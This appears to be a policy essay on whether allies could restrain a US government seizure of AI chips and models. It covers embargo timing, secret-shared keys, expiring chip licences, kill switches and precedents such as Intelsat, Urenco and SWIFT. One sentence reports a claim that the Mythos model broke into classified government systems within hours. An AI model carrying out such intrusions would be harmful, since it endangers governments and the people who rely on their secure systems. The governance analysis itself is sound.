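A government can restrict AI in a single evening. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two strongest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the directive.

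The directive covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive didn't require a general shutdown. But Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, as Brookings explains, so Americans lost access too.

Anthropic complied but disagreed. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed involved only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair legal process.

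The government didn't take over any chips or use the models itself, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. So the case is better evidence of how quickly a company will obey than of what officials would do with a data centre. Officials also used an ordinary export control, which the Commerce Department already had the staff and legal authority to issue.

An embargo that began the same evening would have achieved almost nothing before Washington lifted the order nearly three weeks later. At the current growth rate, three weeks without new chips would leave computing capacity about 5 per cent below trend, and data centres would have been installing earlier deliveries for much of that time. Allied governments did not try an embargo. ChinaTalk lists the loss of Fable among the disputes over which allies "did not blow up".

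The allies would also run short sooner than the government they were trying to punish. Washington could order American companies to cut off their models and cloud services on the first day, long before the embargo delayed any chip deliveries to American data centres. Even Noetra, Japan's effort to build its own AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American rules. Brookings recommends that middle powers buy reserves of advanced chips together and keep openly available models as a fallback. Such reserves could help the allies keep an embargo going long enough to have an effect, though they wouldn't make it work any faster.

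### What a leader could do before shortages began

The existing stock of chips is large enough for most things a government might want to do at home. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them to serve around a billion users. That half was less than a tenth of the compute then operating in the United States. Monitoring people continuously would take more compute per person than answering their questions, but the United States has only about 340 million people, roughly a third of the number OpenAI served. A leader could begin reading their messages and ranking their loyalty without new chips.

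Some uses of the chips would take very little time. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that the AI model Mythos broke into nearly all of the American government's classified systems within hours. Miotti campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and doesn't describe the conditions of the attack. But if a model can do anything close to that, a leader could use it against opponents, courts or foreign governments long before an embargo had any effect.

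The leader could also train new models. A million H100-equivalents can train dozens of models at once, each with as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Newer models need much more compute, but the United States has many millions of H100-equivalents.

A government could get more compute for frontier AI by taking it from other users. The five biggest frontier AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while perhaps 11.5 million were operating in the United States. The rest ran advertising systems, other companies' cloud services and similar work. Giving all of it to frontier AI would nearly double the compute those projects had, an increase equal to about eight months of normal growth. This would disrupt many businesses, and not every chip is suitable for training large models. Even so, a leader who accepted the disruption might not notice an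 embargo for most of its first year.

### How faster AI progress changes the window

Faster growth in chip supply makes an embargo more damaging, because the government misses out on more new chips each month. At the 2023 growth rate of sixfold a year, after one year it would have 17 per cent of what it would have had without the embargo, instead of 40 per cent. Faster progress in software has the opposite effect, because it lets the government do more with the chips it has. Epoch AI points out that companies can research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

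For example, suppose a leader needs AI three times as capable as today's, with capability measured simply as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If software efficiency triples each year, the leader gets there in 12 months without new chips, compared with about six and a half months with normal chip deliveries, so the embargo causes a delay of about five and a half months. If software efficiency grows tenfold each year, the leader gets there in less than six months under the embargo, compared with about four months otherwise, a delay of only about seven weeks.

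Software may not improve that fast when chips are scarce, because researchers need compute for their experiments and, increasingly, to run AI assistants. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. An embargo could slow research as well as the use of finished models. But a government that had taken chips from advertising and other businesses could probably protect its research for several months.

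Forethought thinks allied leverage will decline as American AI advances. It argues that with superintelligence, the United States might be powerful enough to dominate without its allies' support. It therefore urges middle powers to secure access to frontier AI early and to seek kill switches on American data centres, since the threat to withhold chips may be worth little later. This forecast depends on AI removing physical shortages quickly. A very capable model might help engineers design a substitute for a Dutch lithography machine, but they would still have to polish the mirrors, build the factory and test the chips. If that took three years, allies would keep some influence in the meantime over a leader who needed more chips, but much less over one who could achieve his aims with the chips he had seized.

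## Whether shared control survives when the host country breaks the deal

To restrain a leader who already has enough chips, the allies would need some control over those chips or the models that run on them. The host state's police and courts give it a large advantage in controlling both, while the allies may have only a treaty that nobody in the host state is willing to enforce.

Putting data centres in other countries only partly protects them from seizure by one government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviews 775 data centres outside the United States to estimate how often an operator's nationality could bring a facility under foreign law. It concludes that a country can't be sure of controlling a data centre on its own soil if a foreign company runs it. Half of the data centres in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would be outside the United States.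 If American companies ran them, a president could send police to the American half and order the companies to hand over control of the rest.

Engineers have proposed several ways to give the partners physical control instead of just legal rights.

### Splitting a key among governments

Secret sharing, the method that Forethought suggests for model weights, is easiest to follow with only three governments. Suppose the Netherlands, Japan and the United States want any two of them to be able to unlock a model, but none of them alone. The key is the number 7, and they hide it in a straight line that starts at that height:

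y = 7 + 3x

The Netherlands gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. Japan gets the height at x = 2, which is 13, and the United States gets the height at x = 3, which is 16. Any two of them can draw the line and find where it starts, at x = 0. For example, the Dutch and American points are two steps apart and differ by 6, so the line rises 3 per step and starts at 10 − 3 = 7. A government with only one point learns nothing about where the line starts, because lines through that point can start at any height. Real systems use enormous numbers, and the parties can create their shares together so that nobody ever sees the whole key.

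But to use the key, they have to assemble it on some computer, and whoever controls that computer could keep a copy. Threshold signatures avoid this. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular message, but anyone can check it. In a very simplified version, the signature is the key multiplied by a number that represents the message. If the key is 7 and the number 4 represents "start this training run", the signature is 7 × 4 = 28.

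The Netherlands multiplies its share by 4 and gets 40, and the United States does the same and gets 64. The line through these two new points rises 12 per step, so it starts at 40 − 12 = 28. That number is the signature, and the two countries have produced it without either learning that the key is 7. In this toy version, anyone could divide 28 by 4 to find the key, but real schemes use arithmetic designed to make that division infeasible.

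Both methods are in everyday use. Companies that hold cryptocurrency for others use threshold signatures. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, gave seven people from different countries cards that protect the backup of its most important key. Restoring the backup takes five of the seven cards.

Nobody has built anything similar for frontier AI. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working, and put joint cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". It has no prototype, and its designers would still have to decide who holds the keys, how much delay the signing may add, and what happens if a government doesn't answer.

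Divided keys protect a model best when nobody is using it. A chip has to read the weights to answer any question, so a model that serves the public is always unlocked somewhere. Under Forethought's design, much of that work would happen in data centres in the American half of the project. A president who seized them would therefore probably find the current models already running, whatever keys the allies held. The keys would still protect stored copies and any new model the project hadn't released.

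Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a trusted execution environment, which can shield data from the computer's owner while the processor works on it. But Ansari notes that Nvidia designed the H100's version for clouds that many customers share, and that it doesn't protect the chip from physical attack. A host state would possess the chips and have plenty of time to study them.

### Licences that expire

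A signature restrains the host only if the chips cannot work without it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work like temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a set amount of computation, and the chip then shuts down or slows until its operator gets another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a pause button, because a government or an international body could use it to halt work on chips that companies have already installed.

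The chips eventually stop working if the partners stop signing renewals, as with the regular signed messages in Bostrom's proposal. Whether this restrains the host depends on how many governments must sign each renewal. The table assumes that nine governments have one signature each and that the host always gives its own.

| Signatures needed to renew | Can the host renew alone? | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
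|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 9 | Yes | 9, including the host |
| 4 of 9 | No | 6 |
| 6 of 9 | No | 4 |
| All 9 | No | 1 |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests the rule in the top row, under which a licence from any one of a set of governments could be enough. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that the rule is attractive because no group of states could disable a rival's chips unless every state in the set agreed. This protects a country from its partners, but it does not protect the partners from a host that signs its own licences. The United States would presumably prefer this rule, and the allies would need one of the others.

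The length of the licence matters too. If licences last three months, a leader who acts the day after a renewal has nearly three months of full computing power, which may be enough to win an election or crush an opposition. Weekly licences would leave much less time, but the governments would have to renew them 52 times a year, and a missed renewal could stop a hospital's AI along with everything else. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise for a related problem, updating the rules built into chips. Every government would have to sign each new set of rules, which might last three months. If the governments disagreed, a majority could extend the old set, so no single government could bring everything to a halt.

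An expired licence might not stop a chip completely. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. If every AI chip in the United States at the end of 2025 had slowed that much, together they would still have done the work of about 140,000 H100s. A leader couldn't compete at the frontier with that much computing power, but could probably still run a surveillance programme.

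None of this has been built for AI chips yet. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock later, but controls that could withstand a determined government are much harder to build. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and another 4 years to get them into enough chips.

That second figure may be too pessimistic, given how fast the stock of compute is growing. If every new chip needed a licence from a certain day and total compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, licensed chips would provide 60 per cent of it after one year and 84 per cent after two. But the older chips, which are all the chips the country had when the scheme began, would still work without a licence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that engineers could design and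 test one kind of control in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, though the host would have to let them in to do it.

### Who would design, build and inspect the chips

Washington can give Nvidia orders, so the allies would have little reason to trust a lock that Nvidia had designed to restrain Washington.

Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways round this. The partners could adapt an open design such as OpenTitan, a publicly documented security chip, and have experts from every country examine it. They could design a new one together and make each side justify every choice. If they trusted each other very little, each bloc could build its own security processor, and a chip would work only if the two processors agreed. That might double the cost of the security hardware, for example from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

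The factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing a representative of each major bloc at every plant and having someone other than the manufacturer test each security processor. Inspectors would also examine about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. If 1,000 devices had a hidden flaw, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 flawed devices, it would be above 99 per cent, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the flaw.

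The allies are unusually well placed to do this work, because most AI processors and memory come from their factories. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the system by producing them without the controls, but no state can yet make frontier chips by itself. The allies could therefore use licences to limit what a host does with its installed chips, and an embargo to keep it from replacing them.

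Ansari doesn't expect any of this hardware to be tamper-proof, and recommends aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. That standard is sensible for a government that wants to cheat in secret, but it won't deter a leader who has openly sent soldiers into the data centres.

Shared controls could make a seizure worse. Aarne and Petrie worry that one state might remove the controls from its own chips while its partners' chips remained restricted. The partners would then be weaker than if they had never agreed to any controls, at least until they could remove their own. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on checking one another's compliance, without automatic enforcement, would probably be more stable, since the partners could stop complying as soon as they caught a violation.

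### Remote kill switches

A kill switch acts faster than a licence because the partners don't have to wait for the licence to expire. The best-known example is the switch reported on ASML's EUV machines at TSMC. According to the Taipei Times, ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could use the switch, and the Dutch government ran simulations of a Chinese invasion to judge the risk. ASML declined to comment. Even if the switch works as described, it belongs to ASML, not to a government.

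AI chips have no comparable kill switch. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company statement from August 2025, rules out adding one and calls such switches single points of failure. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The chip gave the government built-in access, and researchers found serious flaws in it. NVIDIA isn't neutral, because it has customers to reassure, but the danger is real. If any partner could use the switch alone, an attacker would only need to break into the worst defended government.

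The controls closest to being used mostly help Washington monitor chips abroad. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills that senators want to attach to the defence bill, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this", although the industry's trade group had called the requirement potentially infeasible. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its monitoring software. Neither measure would give Dutch or Japanese officials any information about data centres in the United States.

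In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include offline licences. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one place. That depends on the operator being loyal to the agreement, and after a seizure the person at the power controls would be working for the host.

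### Intelsat and its American rivals

Governments have shared control of strategic technology before, and some partners broke or outgrew the deal. Intelsat is the precedent Forethought knows best. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed American support plus another 12.5 per cent of the votes. For some, including budgets and launches, the additional 12.5 per cent dropped to 8.5 per cent if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but couldn't block it if those three sided with the United States.

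Every member could use the satellites through its own ground stations. The allies also gained power over time. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

The Intelsat agreement also allowed separate satellite systems. A country that wanted one had to consult Intelsat first, but the members could only make recommendations. European and Arab countries soon set up regional systems. In November 1984, President Reagan declared that private American competitors to Intelsat were in the national interest. American regulators began approving them the following year, over the objections of Intelsat's management. PanAmSat, the first of them, launched a satellite in 1988. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

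The United States had seized nothing, but it no longer cared whether the shared system was the only one. The same could happen to a joint AI project if its largest member stayed in but put its best chips and researchers into a national programme. Intelsat for AGI would forbid such a programme, but under Forethought's draft treaty, enforcement counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto any action against itself.

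The United States also controlled the launches that the shared system needed. When France and West Germany built two communications satellites called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch them only if their owners didn't use them to compete with Intelsat. They were launched as experimental satellites in 1974 and 1975. The episode helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Europe waited about five years for that rocket, which would be a very long time in AI.

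### Urenco and Eurodif

Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel to AI, because the equipment sits on a host country's territory and keeps working for years. In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, enriches uranium for power stations, but the same technology can make material for bombs. A joint committee of the three governments supervises Urenco and must agree unanimously on matters such as safeguards, exports and technology transfers. Any of the three can therefore block a sale, and each has an enrichment plant on its own territory.

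The veto was tested hardest in the late 1970s, when Urenco had a contract to supply enriched uranium to Brazil. The Dutch parliament wanted stronger guarantees about the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce, while Britain and West Germany wanted to go ahead. The Dutch held up approval for many months, then let the sale proceed in 1978. One partner could delay the others and get them to take its concerns more seriously, but found it hard to keep refusing two allies with money at stake.

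The treaty was less effective against theft. In the mid-1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. Stolen model weights would be easier to carry than those designs. Urenco's later plants abroad received centrifuges as sealed "black boxes", so that local staff could run them without learning how to make them. A chip with a protected area for model weights follows the same idea.

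No partner has ever tried to seize the Urenco plant it hosts, so we can't tell from the treaty's long life whether it would prevent a seizure. A host that seized its plant would have working centrifuges, but its partners would still have their own and the knowledge to build more. This spread of plants and knowledge among the partners seems the most useful feature for an allied AI project to copy, and the hardest, because the United States has so much more compute than everyone else.

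Eurodif had the opposite arrangement, with several owners and one plant. France, Italy, Belgium and Spain built an enrichment plant in southern France during the 1970s. Iran bought an indirect 10 per cent stake in 1975, with a right to a tenth of the output, and lent about $1 billion towards construction. After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government cancelled its nuclear contracts and asked for its money back. France withheld repayment for years, and refused to deliver Iran's share of the uranium when Iran later wanted it. In a 1991 settlement, France agreed to repay the loan with interest, and Iran kept its stake but got no uranium.

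Both sides had broken commitments, and few people now wish France had sent the uranium. Still, the case shows that a share in a plant gives its owner little control when another country hosts it. Iran could neither use the plant nor stop it. It could only argue about money, and its officials later cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. An ally with equity in an American AI project, but no key and no data centre, would be in a similar position.

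### Nuclear weapons with two keys

From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American-made Thor missiles under a dual-key system. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither government could carry out a nuclear launch alone.

The arrangements elsewhere in Europe were looser. In 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases and worried that little more than a guard or two kept allied forces away from American bombs. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. The United States still stores bombs in several allied countries, whose pilots would drop them. It holds the codes, and the host country can refuse to fly the mission.

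Turkey strained this arrangement in July 2016, when the authorities cut off outside power to Incirlik air base during a failed coup. Outside experts believed about 50 American bombs were stored there. The base ran on generators for about a week, and police arrested its Turkish commander for allegedly helping the plotters. Nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs. Anyone who tried would have faced American guards, underground vaults and weapons that don't work without a code.

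Incirlik is the best precedent for stopping a host, but it depends on conditions that AI doesn't meet. A nuclear bomb can deter while locked in a vault for fifty years, whereas an AI model is useful only while it is unlocked and running. The United States was also much stronger than Turkey and had its own soldiers on the base. In an AI project, the partners holding the keys would be weaker than the host. Dutch soldiers seem unlikely to be stationed at a data centre in Texas, and their presence would probably not deter a US president from seizing it.

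When American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in 1983, many people wanted a dual-key system like Thor's. Washington was willing if Britain paid for the missiles, but Margaret Thatcher's government thought that too expensive and relied on an American promise that any use would be a joint decision. Allies may well make the same choice about AI if a promise is easy to get and a kill switch would mean a fight with Washington.

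### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

SWIFT, the bank messaging service based in Belgium, shows that the host can also lose control. Its member banks own it, and central banks from the main economies oversee it. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks because an EU regulation required it to. Most of them returned in 2016 after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

The United States left that nuclear agreement in 2018, and SWIFT then faced both the restored American sanctions and the EU's ban on complying with them. The US Treasury warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it kept serving the banks on the American list. On 5 November, the day the sanctions returned, SWIFT announced it was suspending some Iranian banks to protect the stability of the financial system. The EU called the decision regrettable but didn't reverse it.

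European governments then set up their own channel for trade with Iran, called INSTEX. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

SWIFT was based in Belgium and subject to EU law, but it complied with Washington's demands because it and its member banks couldn't do without the American financial system. The operators of allied data centres would be similarly exposed, since they need American chips and software. If a president seized the American half of a joint AI project, the operators of the allied half might be unwilling to defy Washington even if they were legally free to carry on. To prevent this, the allies would have to choose operators with little business in the United States and stock up on spare parts beforehand.

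### Stopping a seizure, revealing it or raising its price

A takeover by soldiers would be obvious, but partners could miss a quieter one. An administration might divert a tenth of the project's chips to a secret programme, or use the chip registry it inherited to cut off critics. Inspectors and cameras could catch this, and Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could start using them immediately, while most of the technical methods need years of research. They also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers. All of these depend on access, which the host can withdraw, but suddenly sending the inspectors home would warn its partners that it may be breaking the deal.

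Once the other members detect a violation, they have to respond to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that relies on monitoring, with sanctions and visa bans for violators and, if necessary, action to disrupt their AI development. The two countries would each be strong enough to punish the other. Detection is less useful in an alliance led by the United States alone, because no other member is strong enough to punish the United States.

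| Safeguard | Does it exist? | Effect on a seizure by the host |
|---|---|---|
| Divided keys | In other fields, not for frontier AI | Stops the use of locked models, but not of models already running |
| Expiring licences that need allied signatures | Designs only | Could stop licensed chips, after a delay |
| Kill switches | Reportedly on EUV machines; not on Nvidia's chips | Could stop data centres quickly, if the host can't disable them |
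| Inspectors, cameras and location checks | Yes, at least in simple forms | Reveal a hidden seizure |
| Data centres in several countries, with independent operators | Possible now | Raise the price and leave the partners with working AI |
| Votes, shares and treaty rights | Yes | Raise the price only |

The consequences could still deter a seizure. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that can keep an AI agreement or break it and race. A perceived 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement if each values winning the race about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and the first to break the agreement has up to a 75 per cent chance of winning. But the model treats each bloc as a single player with steady interests. A president who faces prison after the next election might value winning far more than this, and might give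 little weight to a disaster that the whole country would share.

Allies could improve their chances by using the safeguards that exist now while they develop the others. They could keep unreleased models encrypted with keys divided among them, run their own data centres with their own staff, and insist on inspectors from the beginning, while the United States still wants something from them. Adding licences later would be much harder, because the number of chips that will never need a licence grows every month.
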